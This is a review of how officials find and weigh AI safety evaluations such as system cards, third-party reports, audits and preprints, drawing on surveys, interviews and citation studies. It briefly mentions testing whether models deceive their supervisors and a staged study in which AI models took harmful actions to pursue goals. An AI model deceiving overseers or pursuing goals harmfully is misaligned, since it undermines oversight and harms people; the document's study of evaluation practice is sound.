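# Policymakers' access to AI safety evaluations published outside peer-reviewed venues

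## Safety evaluations as grey literature and the routes to officials

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, in order to judge the risk it poses. For instance, testers may check whether a model would help a novice carry out a cyberattack, or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. Officials (legislators, their staff, civil servants and regulators) need the results to write and enforce rules for AI models and to decide which models a government should buy. Few of the results appear in scientific journals. Developers publish many of them on their own websites, and others come from evaluation organisations, government institutes and academics who post papers before peer review.

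Librarians call such material grey literature. *Where is the evidence?* (Lawrence, Houghton and colleagues, 2014), an Australian study of the documents that policy workers use, defines it as material that organisations produce and publish without going through commercial or scholarly publishers. The term covers reports, briefings, evaluations and data sets, but not books, journal articles, emails or minutes. It refers to how a document is published, not to its quality, so a ministry's statistics and an advocacy group's position paper are both grey literature. Policy workers in the study said they value this material because it is timely, usually free and often about matters that journals do not cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, makes a similar distinction between sources. It gives priority to peer-reviewed papers where they exist and treats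 model cards, system cards and company safety reports as "current-generation grey evidence".

### Why journals play so small a part

Peer review is slow compared with the release of AI models. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual wait for a verdict on a paper at several months, and a full cycle of rejection and revision can take years. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days.

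Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4's system card through something like journal review in *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*. They downloaded OpenAI's report on 22 March 2023 and collected comments from 12 reviewers in six countries. Their review appeared almost ten months later, on 18 January 2024. By then companies were building GPT-4 into products for education, finance and healthcare, and no editor could have held the report back until OpenAI answered the criticisms.

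Control of the models matters as much as speed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers hold the models, the training data and the records of internal tests, and decide who else gets access and in what form. An academic cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may itself contain information useful for making them. But *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences are often the ones that outsiders can least reproduce. (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference; in that field conferences do much of the reviewing that journals do elsewhere.)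 The argument comes from a position paper and rests on an interpretation of transparency indices and earlier studies, not a count of claims.

### Who writes, pays for and checks each document

A **system card** is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known limits. The developer writes and pays for it, and no outsider has to approve the text. Some developers use the older name "model card", which comes from a template that researchers proposed in 2019. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that this template had no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements, which a company writes about itself and someone else then has to verify.

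A **third-party evaluation report** comes from an organisation other than the developer, such as METR or Apollo Research, which both specialise in testing advanced models. Philanthropic donors and AI companies fund most of this work. The evaluator usually signs a confidential contract, and the developer can influence the evaluation's scope, its timing and what the evaluator may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work may soften their findings, though it bases this warning on incentives rather than on the conduct of any particular evaluator.

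An **audit** is a formal check of a model or a developer against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work with deep access to non-public information, and they judged that at the end of 2025 such auditing did not yet exist as a practice. However, they count METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. If the developer pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, because it earned about as much from consulting for Enron ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million). They propose a non-profit body to hold AI auditors to account under government-approved standards, modeled on the board that inspects financial auditors in the United States.

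A **government test report** describes tests by a state body, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund it, and the institute's own staff check it before release. Much government testing is never made public in any detail. Several institutes also test models jointly, but an institute named on a joint report may not have run the models. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed new tasks, translations and annotation to the 2025 exercise but had no documented part in running a model. A government that co-signs a test report may therefore be unable to repeat the test.

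A **preprint** is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review. Academics, evaluators and developers' employees all write them, on grants or on salary, and some preprints later pass review at a journal or conference. Comments from other scientists can serve as a check in the meantime, but Aczel and colleagues note that many preprints receive none. A preprint can look like a peer-reviewed paper. OpenAI, for example, wrote its GPT-4 report in the style of an academic paper and posted it on a preprint server without journal review.

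### Four routes to an official

The simplest route is public release, in which a developer or evaluator posts a document and an official or a member of staff reads it. The public version may lack passages that others have seen. For example, under a policy of April 2026, Anthropic promises to keep redactions in its public risk reports to a minimum and gives external reviewers a private version.

Some laws create a second route by requiring developers to send documents to a regulator. For example, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI submit a safety document called a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules for such models. A regulator can therefore hold material that legislators and the public never see.

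Governments can also produce evidence by testing models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, the institute adds manual work for another week or two, and after a large jump in capability it brings in domain experts to probe the model for several weeks. Brundage and colleagues credit British and American pre-release tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. The institute considers the science too young to certify any system as safe, so its results show officials only a model's capabilities and weaknesses at the time of testing.

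Officials often read no evaluations themselves and rely on an intermediary, such as a parliamentary library, a think tank, an advocate or an expert panel. Examples of intermediaries' work include the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel of scientists summarises the evidence for governments, and published scorecards that grade developers' safety policies. Intermediaries save officials time, but they also choose which test results to include and how to describe them.

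Evaluations of a single model can reach officials by several routes at once. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, while UK AISI and CETaS, a British research centre, published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, but Anthropic had still redacted key sections of the risk report and relied heavily on internal methods for its capability tests. An official who reads about such a model in three briefings should ask how many sets of tests the briefings draw on, because two summaries of the same system card are still one source.

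### Finding, assessing and filtering

Three steps separate an evaluation's publication from its use in a decision. Someone has to find the document, which depends on its discoverability, or how easily a person who needs it can learn that it exists and locate it. Someone has to assess whether its tests support its conclusions. And someone has to filter, choosing which documents officials will read and rely on. The order can vary. For example, a researcher in a parliamentary library may discard a report because of its publisher's name before anyone has assessed its methods.

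Studies of how officials use evidence tend to combine these steps. Lawrence and colleagues, for instance, give a single figure for all three, reporting that 45% of their respondents had major problems with finding material and with the time needed to sift and evaluate it. The distinction matters when choosing remedies, because a central register of system cards would make them easier to find but would not help a legislator's aide who cannot tell a strong test from a weak one. Research designs also differ in which steps they capture. A count of citations in policy documents records only the documents that survived filtering, and cannot show whether officials never found the others or read and rejected them.

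### What a free document costs to use

Anyone can download a system card for free, which is an advantage over journal articles, whose price was one of the access problems that 43% of the Australian respondents reported. However, price is only a small part of the difficulty of access.

Officials need staff time to read a safety evaluation and expertise to judge it. Governments struggle to hire and keep people with that expertise, partly because they cannot match private salaries. Checking an evaluation also requires access to the model, and Brundage and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written chain of reasoning, and white-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity. A tester may also need training data, internal documentation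 or a version of the model without its safety training. Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, and an official's staff with an ordinary subscription have no more than that.

According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, a reader evaluating a claim that a model refuses 94% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark for such refusals, would need the prompts, the procedure for judging answers, the scoring rubric and the exact version of the model. Developers often leave some of this out. Even with all of this information, a second tester may get a different number, because companies update models during a test period and sometimes substitute weaker versions when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone.

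Evaluators also depend on whoever pays for their computing. Adan and colleagues hold that independent evaluation requires the freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last long enough to keep testing. An evaluator that runs its tests on free credits from a developer may be fully free to publish but unable to test the next model if the developer withdraws the credits.

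### What peer review checks

In peer review, an editor screens a manuscript and invites experts in the same field to judge it independently and recommend whether to publish it. The editor then decides, often after revisions. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* lists the goals of peer review as checking that the research meets appropriate standards, helping authors improve it, and judging its originality, significance and fit with the journal. Only some of these goals concern reliability. A careful repeat of a known test on a new model might be rejected solely for lack of originality, even though it is what a regulator wants.

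Peer review catches fewer errors than its reputation suggests. In an experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper. Reviewers also disagree. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The *BMJ* papers described medical trials, so the exact detection rate may not carry over to machine learning.

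One cause of missed errors is that reviewers seldom have the data or the code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* observes, and so cannot check the most important parts of an analysis. This problem is familiar to readers of system cards, and Gallifant and colleagues encountered it with GPT-4. Their reviewers could judge which risks OpenAI had covered and object that it gave too few estimates of uncertainty, but they could only speculate about bias because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. Formal journal review would not have changed that unless the journal had also obtained the data.

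Peer review can improve papers. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a study of medical trials in which reviewers missed more omissions than they caught, but authors considered most of the requested changes improvements, such as a clearer statement of what the trial measured or a conclusion toned down to match the results. A 2003 Cochrane Collaboration review found little evidence that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research. But few researchers have run randomised studies of the question, as *Peer Review* points out, so the finding reflects a shortage of evidence more than a demonstrated failure.

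System cards arguably need more cautious conclusions above all, since no editor can make a developer weaken its claim that a model is safe enough to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS take on that role. Authors would publish their test materials or, if these are too dangerous, show them to reviewers in confidence. Those who could do neither could not claim on that evidence that a model falls below a danger threshold. Until the conference adopts such a rule, even a peer-reviewed safety claim may rest on tests that nobody else can repeat.

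When a document has not been peer reviewed, policymakers have reason to ask who else has checked it, and the answer is sometimes reassuring. METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, which journal reviewers usually cannot do. But evaluators like METR need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model, a pressure that anonymous reviewers do not normally face.

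## Surveys and interviews with officials

Surveys and interviews can show how officials choose what to read and whether they ask who has checked it. An Australian survey of policy workers and an American survey of former environmental regulators covered these questions, but neither concerned AI. Two interview studies from 2024 concerned AI tests, but most of the interviewees build, test or study models and have no part in regulating them.

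### Who answered the Australian survey

Lawrence and colleagues ran three online surveys in 2013. They received answers from 943 people who use information for public policy, 144 organisations that produce it, and 114 libraries and other services that collect it. The users worked in government, education, civil society organisations and business, and the published figures mostly combine these four sectors, so they describe a much wider group than officials.

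The respondents chose to take part, and the researchers warn against treating their answers as typical of their sectors. They advertised all three surveys through the newsletter and website of Policy Online, a database of policy documents, and acknowledged that this might explain why 30% of the users named Policy Online as an important source. People who subscribe to such a newsletter already want grey literature, so the survey probably overstates how much of it an ordinary policy worker reads. The surveys also have no response rate, because nobody can count the people who saw the open invitation and did not answer.

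### What policy workers read and how they find it

The users estimated that grey literature made up 60% or more of the material they consulted and took up about a third of their working time. Four in five said losing access to it would severely affect their work. The table shows how they rated some of the main types of document.

| Type of document | Use it regularly or occasionally | Rate it important or very important | Have difficulty finding it |
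|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 86% | 81% | 25% |
| Journal articles | 85% | 75% | 20% |
| Discussion papers | 81% | 69% | 20% |
| Briefings, guides and reviews | 80% | 66% | 20% |
| Data sets | about two-thirds | 61% | about one-third |
| Evaluations | more than half | 45% | 43% |

"Evaluations" here means assessments of things like public programmes, not tests of AI models. As with AI safety evaluations, whoever pays for the work often decides whether anyone else sees it. One consultant told the researchers that agencies never released many of the project evaluations they had commissioned. In the previous year, 74% of organisations that produce policy research had left at least some of it unpublished, and more than 40% of producers gave a sponsor's refusal as a reason. Libraries did little to make up for this, since only 30% of the collecting services gathered evaluations.

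Almost all users (95%) used a search engine daily or weekly to find documents. They relied on sources they already knew for news of recent publications. More than three-quarters rated the websites of key organisations, email newsletters and tips from colleagues as important, but only 22% rated social media as important. If officials still work this way, those who subscribe to an AI evaluator's newsletter will hear of a new report at once, while those who have never heard of the evaluator will depend on a colleague to pass it on.

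Users chose among documents mainly by topic (98%), availability online (93%), visibility in search engines (80%) and date (75%). A trusted source mattered to 66%. A reader can check most of these in a few seconds, and none of them concerns whether the research was sound. Respondents in education cared more about academic markers of quality, and 75% of them rated peer-reviewed journals as important, compared with about half of those in government and in civil society organisations. This suggests that many policy workers would not rule out a system card solely because it lacked journal review. Its publisher's reputation might matter more to them, and later researchers have tested this with experiments.

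### Where the figures on barriers come from

The two best-known figures from the study, 45% for trouble finding and sifting material and 43% for trouble with access, come from an open-ended question. The researchers asked users what issues they had in accessing information and research, then sorted the written replies into themes. They received 575 replies, from about 60% of the users.

The discussion paper presents both figures as shares of all "information users". If they are instead shares of the 575 people who wrote something, as the method suggests, about 260 people complained about finding and sifting and about 250 about access, each a little over a quarter of the 943. People who left the space empty may have had no difficulties, or no time to describe them. The wording also invited complaints, and only 4% used the space to say that they had none. But respondents were not given a list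 of problems, so those who mentioned finding and sifting had thought of it themselves.

The theme of access combined several problems, including the cost of journal articles and market research and the difficulty of getting documents from government. The 43% therefore doesn't measure how many people were held back by journal prices alone. Separately, 44% of users said they would use some types of material more often if they were easier to find or access, which gives some support to the finding that access was a problem.

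Fewer people, 14%, said that poor production made it hard to judge whether a document was credible. Some complained that documents lacked a date or an author, and one said it was often unclear who had funded the work or whether anyone had reviewed it. Yet 55% of the producing organisations said they often or always had their material peer reviewed, so some of the documents that users could not assess had probably passed a review that the publisher never mentioned. Lawrence and colleagues proposed standard symbols to show what level of review a document had received. Developers could do something similar with little effort by stating on the first page of a system card which outsiders had read it and what they had been allowed to see.

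Documents also disappear. About half of the users came across a dead link at least once a week, and those who kept looking for the document spent an average of 17 minutes on the search. Only 26% of the producers had any plan to prevent dead links. An upgrade to the Australian parliament's website broke the links to its committee reports and to everything its library had published. AI developers likewise keep system cards on their own websites, so a legislator's citation of one may stop working when the company reorganises its pages.

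### Former regulators on public comments

Before a US agency finalizes a new rule, it generally publishes a draft, calls for comments and must consider those it receives. Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne surveyed 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators about what influences such rules. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of comments on AI policy by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), these former regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* gives scientists matching advice and also lists testimony at hearings as useful to regulators.

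This evidence suggests that an AI evaluator is more likely to influence an agency by submitting test results and stating what rule they support. It is harder to say how good the results have to be. A journal article and a developer's system card both contain data, but a regulator who values data may trust one far more than the other.

The EPA's experience may also be a poor guide to AI. Toxicologists have long-established methods for testing chemicals, and a regulator can compare a new study with many earlier ones, whereas AI testers have few agreed methods. A regulator short of expert staff might also welcome technical detail but be unable to check it.

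### What interviewees could not learn from AI tests

Many of the numbers in system cards come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers share to compare models. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The three in policy were two research scientists and a senior manager, and Hardy and colleagues do not identify any of them as a legislator or regulator. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional contacts, social media posts and referrals from earlier interviewees.

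All three groups used benchmarks to compare the performance of models. This was often enough for academic researchers, because a higher score is a publishable result. But one policy interviewee said that benchmarks meant to inform policy have to measure what a model can do in absolute terms. If a new model answers 60% of the questions in a virology test and its predecessor answered 40%, an official learns that the new model knows more virology, but not whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. The interviewee considered absolute risk much harder to assess, because people use models in ways that benchmarks do not reproduce.

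He also stressed that good tests depend heavily on specialists. In his work, experts in the relevant field wrote the questions and marking rules, while he supplied the technical infrastructure. He said it is very hard to build a test of a task you cannot do yourself. Officials who read the results have the same problem, since few of them could do the task either.

Another policy interviewee, who studies how to assess future models, put a high value on people trying a model out. He argued that most of today's benchmarks will be useless for the models of five years from now, but people will still be able to interact with those models and form a view. This is a reasonable argument for giving officials direct experience of AI models. It helps less when an official has to justify a decision in writing, because other people can't easily check an impression formed in conversation with a model.

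Interviewees generally gave more weight to bad results than to good ones. A low score could stop a model from going further, but a high score did not guarantee its release. One research scientist who worked on products became nervous when colleagues said that a benchmark showed a model was ready to launch. Regulators could similarly treat a worrying safety evaluation as a reason to intervene without treating a reassuring one as clearance. However, interviewees gave differing accounts of how benchmarks affect decisions in practice. A research engineer described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a software developer had never seen anyone launch or withhold a model because of a benchmark.

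Hardy and colleagues interpreted the interviews using a theory of why people adopt new technology. According to the theory, people take up a tool if they expect it to do the job, find it easy to use, see that others want them to use it and have the support they need. Public benchmarks did well on the last three conditions, but people in policy and product work did not expect the scores to answer their questions. Australian policy workers most often described trouble finding or affording the documents they wanted, whereas Hardy's interviewees could easily get benchmark scores but doubted that they were useful.

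The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examines the same gap by drawing on people closer to the production of tests. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, reviewed the literature on testing foundation models, which are models such as GPT-4 that can do many kinds of task. It also interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, academic laboratories and civil society organisations between January and April 2024. These experts could therefore explain what officials can learn from evaluations, but not how officials had used them.

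The institute concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot by themselves establish that a model is safe. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave differently in public use, where its safety also depends on its users, its interface and the tools it can operate. If a company fine-tunes a model (trains it further on specialised data), the model may lose some of its safeguards, and a test of the original version will not detect this. An official responsible for a medical chatbot, for example, therefore learns only a limited amount from the underlying model's system card.

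The study also lists the difficulty of interpreting and acting on results among the main problems. This difficulty arises partly because developers and academics design most tests for their own purposes, with little regard for the questions regulators have to answer. The institute recommended that regulators state clearly what they want to learn from evaluations. It also suggested that governments keep some test questions confidential, because developers can train a model on questions they have seen.

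Interviewees proposed three ways for officials to use evaluations, and the Ada Lovelace Institute ranked them by how workable they were at the time. The most workable was exploration, in which officials use test results to decide which risks deserve attention. Investigating a particular model or company came second, and compulsory testing before a model goes on sale came last. By this ranking, a legislator in 2024 had better grounds for using evaluations to choose the subject of a bill than to set a pass mark in it. Most testing was still voluntary then, and the EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. The ranking may have changed since, although new legal duties do not make tests more accurate.

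### Advocates' accounts of briefing officials

Evaluations also reach officials in meetings. Most public evidence about these meetings comes from advocates, some of whom have described their work in online essays. The head of a European think tank, for example, writes that he presents the same study to every group of policymakers he meets, one in which AI models took harmful actions in pursuit of their goals in situations staged by researchers. He also recalls government officials responsible for AI who did not know what a jailbreak is (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). When he discussed Claude Mythos Preview with ministerial staff, they were interested only in risks such as cyberattacks, and even then he was asked whether the model was just hype.

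An American advocate who promoted a draft AI bill in Congress reports that one of the most common questions about his organisation's proposal was which government department would run the new office. In his experience, congressional staff have very little time and respond better to a single worked-out proposal than to a survey of options.

These accounts suggest that an official may know AI safety testing only through one or two studies that an advocate picked because they were easy to explain. The accounts are weak evidence. Both writers argue that donors should pay for more advocacy, and the European acknowledges his interest in the matter. They wrote for readers who largely share their concerns, and they relied on their own memory of private meetings. The officials might remember the conversations differently, or might have read a good deal that they did not mention.

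### Whether officials do what they say

None of these studies reports asking serving officials whether they read system cards. Several of the findings, such as officials' shortage of time and reliance on familiar sources, would probably apply to system cards too. But a survey about policy documents in general cannot show how an official would treat a 200-page report written by the company whose product it describes.

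Self-selection affects the interviews as well as the Australian survey. Hardy and colleagues invited people with recognised expertise and then asked them to suggest others, which tends to reach people who know one another and have strong views on the subject. Officials who have never opened an evaluation are unlikely to volunteer for an hour-long interview about benchmarks, yet their habits matter a great deal to anyone who wants evaluations to influence policy.

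People also describe their own behaviour imperfectly. The Australian estimate that policy workers spent a third of their time on grey literature rests on memory, not on a diary or computer records. Some answers reveal little because hardly anyone would give a different one. Few policy workers would say that a document's topic did not matter, and few former regulators would say that they preferred comments without data.

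Research on US rulemaking shows that stated preferences and decisions can differ widely. Tran and colleagues describe a study in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text of the rule. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. A regulator could therefore value a comment full of data, cite it and still leave the rule unchanged.

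Other studies that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate influence on final rules. This finding and the former EPA regulators' account can both be true. A large company can afford to produce the data and technical recommendations that regulators say they want, so a sincere preference for technical substance could still favour the richest participants. Interviews alone cannot separate the effect of good evidence from the effect of money, but researchers can partly do so by counting which sources officials and commenters cite in their documents.

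## What policy documents and public comments cite

Citation counts record what people put in writing, so they don't depend on people's memory or on how they want to appear to an interviewer. Researchers have counted citations in public comments on AI, where companies, universities and campaigners choose the evidence they want officials to see. They have also counted citations in policy documents on every subject, not just AI. These include committee reports, where the sources have already been through some filtering.

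### Counting the evidence in comments on AI

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model". They kept 40 calls for comments from ten agencies, all closely related to AI and followed up by the agency with a report, guidance or something similar. The calls had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and removed near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. One of their statistical models includes all 2,664 comments but is listed with only 26 calls, so the other 14 may have contributed nothing to the results.

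A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments that they had annotated by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences it returned were correct, and it found about 90% of those marked by hand. For links, both figures were close to 80%. These errors make the totals approximate, but they would distort comparisons between groups only if the model made more mistakes with some groups' comments than with others'. That could happen if, say, businesses favoured footnotes and universities favoured reference lists.

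Simple rules sorted most citations by web address or legal format. For many of the rest, a second model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web to identify the source. The researchers checked 623 of its classifications by hand and found three wrong.

Of the resulting 26,540 citations, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to legal sources. The table compares the organisations that wrote the comments. The second column holds comment length constant, and the last three cover only research.

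| Commenter | Citations per comment, relative to businesses | Research works cited | Works by the commenter's own organisation | Own works that were preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.00 | 748 | 117 | 75 (64%) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 443 | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 173 | 27 | 5 (19%) |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 1,302 | 179 | 87 (49%) |
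| Universities | 2.40 | 1,146 | 462 | 178 (39%) |

A business comment of average length typically contained about four citations, and a university comment of the same length nearly ten. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did, and government bodies cited government sources at more than three times the rate businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more law and government documents than the businesses did, but about as much research. Companies may be leaving legal arguments backed by citations to their associations.

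These findings bear on the concern about "information capture", in which companies gain control of a rule by overwhelming the agency with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments, but noted that AI companies also have influence through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A developer can also supply evidence without citing anything, by describing its own unpublished tests in its comment. A regulator may find this the most informative part of the submission and have no way to check it.

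The researchers also classify the commenters by role, using the political scientist Roger Pielke's typology. They call civil society organisations "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before an official, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow it. The citation counts are weak evidence for this, because a campaign group could cite forty sources that all favour the same policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used each citation.

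### Commenters who cite themselves

In an earlier study of public health consultations, Lauber and colleagues found that the food industry cited its own evidence more often than other commenters did. Tran and colleagues expected the same of businesses in AI, but found no reliable difference between types of organisation. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, including its website, at least once.

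Of 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An official who reads comments from several of these organisations may see long reference lists made up of work by only a few authors.

Citing one's own work is reasonable when one has done the relevant research. Universities did it most, with their own work making up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. But when businesses cited their own research, it was usually unreviewed, with preprints accounting for 75 of the 117 citations (64%). The researchers present this comparison as exploratory, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be between 55% and 72%. Even at 55%, an official would have reason to check whether a paper that a company cites as its own has been reviewed by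 anyone outside the company.

### How much of the cited research was unreviewed

Preprints made up 41.9% (1,867) of the 4,451 research citations whose publication status the researchers could establish. They classified each paper by its status on the day the comment was submitted, so a paper that passed review a month later still counted as a preprint. In a manual check of 180 papers, 94% of the classifications were correct. The preprint share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society organisations, but the differences between types of commenter were not statistically significant after adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly.

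The 1,867 citations referred to 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the other 520 were recent, and some may never have been submitted to a journal or conference, so they did not necessarily fail review. An official who refused to read preprints would have missed about two-fifths of the research that commenters cited, including hundreds of papers that later passed peer review.

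US policy does not treat journal review as the only mark of good science. An executive order of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", directs agencies to base their decisions on reproducible and transparent science. A preprint with open data and code could meet that standard better than a journal article without them, while a system card would meet it poorly if nobody outside the company could repeat its tests.

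Tran and colleagues say their figure closely matches one from Suh and Byrne (2025), whom they credit with finding that citations of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. However, those percentages appear to describe academic papers. Suh, Bang and Han (2025) describe their method in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, an earlier version of the study that has since been withdrawn. They searched Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, for "AI" and "policy", and calculated the share of the resulting papers that cited at least one preprint from a large online server. They state that they did not examine official policy documents. Unless Suh and Byrne changed the method entirely for the later version, their figures do not measure what officials cite.

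The match with the 41.9% is also partly a coincidence, because the two studies measured different things. Suh and colleagues counted papers that cite at least one preprint, so a paper with one preprint among 60 references counts the same as one that cites only preprints. The share rose from 2.8% to 37.8% in the United States, from 4.8% to 38.4% in Europe, and from zero to 42.2% in South Korea. Some of the papers may have had nothing to do with government, because a keyword search does not distinguish government policy from a "policy" in machine learning, which is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. The text and tables are also inconsistent in places, giving 48.1% and 38.4% for Europe in 2024. The general rise is believable because so much AI research now appears first as preprints, but it describes citations in academic papers rather than in policy documents.

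### What the Overton database covers

Researchers often use a database called Overton to count citations in policy documents. Szomszor and Adie (2022) describe how it works (Adie is on Overton's staff). Its software downloads public documents from a chosen list of more than 30,000 organisations, including governments, intergovernmental bodies, think tanks and charities. It then extracts each document's title, authors, date, and references to scholarly work and other policy documents. At the time of their analysis, the database held about 4.5 million policy documents, and the United States was by far the best-covered country.

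The software found references to scholarly work in only 12% of the PDF files, and the 4% with ten or more references supplied 89% of the total. A study based on Overton therefore mostly describes the few documents with many references, such as clinical guidelines and long research reports. Much of what officials write, including short briefings and letters, has no reference list.

The scholarly works were also old, averaging about ten years when a policy document cited them. That may be acceptable in public health, but an evaluation of a ten-year-old AI model would be of little use to anyone regulating a current one. Coverage of computer science was also thin. Szomszor and Adie wanted at least 250 cited papers for each combination of subject and year before making comparisons. Environmental science met this condition in 98% of cases and computer science in 28%.

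### Where the counts lose system cards

Szomszor and Adie analysed only references with a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers and some repositories attach to documents. They left out about two million references to other policy documents, which Overton records separately. A system card on a developer's website normally has no DOI, and AI developers fit none of the organisation types on Overton's list. A committee report that relied on three system cards could therefore appear in such an analysis to cite no evidence. A third-party evaluator's report is more likely to be recorded, provided Overton classes the evaluator as a think tank or charity and collects its publications.

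System cards are hard to find in the data on AI comments too, because Tran and colleagues classified sources largely by where they were hosted. Under their rules, OpenAI's GPT-4 report would count as a research article because OpenAI put it on a preprint server, while a system card on a company's own site would count as a website. A CAISI report at a .gov address would count as a government source. Three accounts of similar tests could therefore fall into three different categories, and readers could learn little from the category about who ran the tests or how well.

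The study probably counted most system cards and evaluators' reports in a residual category of websites that are not news, university or social media pages. This category contained 9,716 citations, more than a third of the total, and mixed technical reports with company blog posts. The researchers say that not knowing what these pages contain is one of the study's main limitations. It also weakens the finding that businesses rely on informal sources, because some of the websites they cited may have been detailed safety evaluations.

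The count probably missed some evaluations for two more reasons. The researchers excluded appendices and other attachments, so they would count a full test report attached to a two-page letter only if the letter cited it. They also required an explicit marker, such as a link or footnote, so a comment that discussed a well-known system card by name without linking to it would not count.

None of these studies reports how often anyone cited a system card or an evaluator's report. But Tran and colleagues extracted the web domain of each page in the residual class, so a researcher could get a first estimate by counting links to developers' and evaluators' sites. The count would show whether commenters bring safety evaluations to regulators at all, and whether developers mostly cite their own.

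### Research that both US parties cite

Evidence that reaches a legislature can be used by only one side. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang used Overton to study 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Only 5 to 6% of the scientific papers cited in these documents were cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side.

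The overlap is low partly because many papers received only one citation and so could not have been cited by both parties. The researchers estimated that the overlap would be 12 to 13% if party made no difference to who cited what, about twice what they observed. Among papers with at least two citations, the overlap was 31% in Congress, compared with an expected 59%, and 21% for think tanks, compared with an expected 51%.

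Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were also about 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. For left-leaning think tanks compared with right-leaning ones, the ratio was more than five to one. Different agendas explain only some of this. Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap in the papers they cited. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage and cited 62 papers between them, with only one in common. The left-leaning one cited work on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, and the right-leaning one cited work on jobs.

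Committee documents are an imperfect guide to what legislators read. Most are hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements, so many of the citations come from people the committee invited. These citations may reflect how each party picks its witnesses more than which papers its members trust. The difference could matter little in practice to an AI evaluator, since whether a report enters the record may depend on an invitation to testify.

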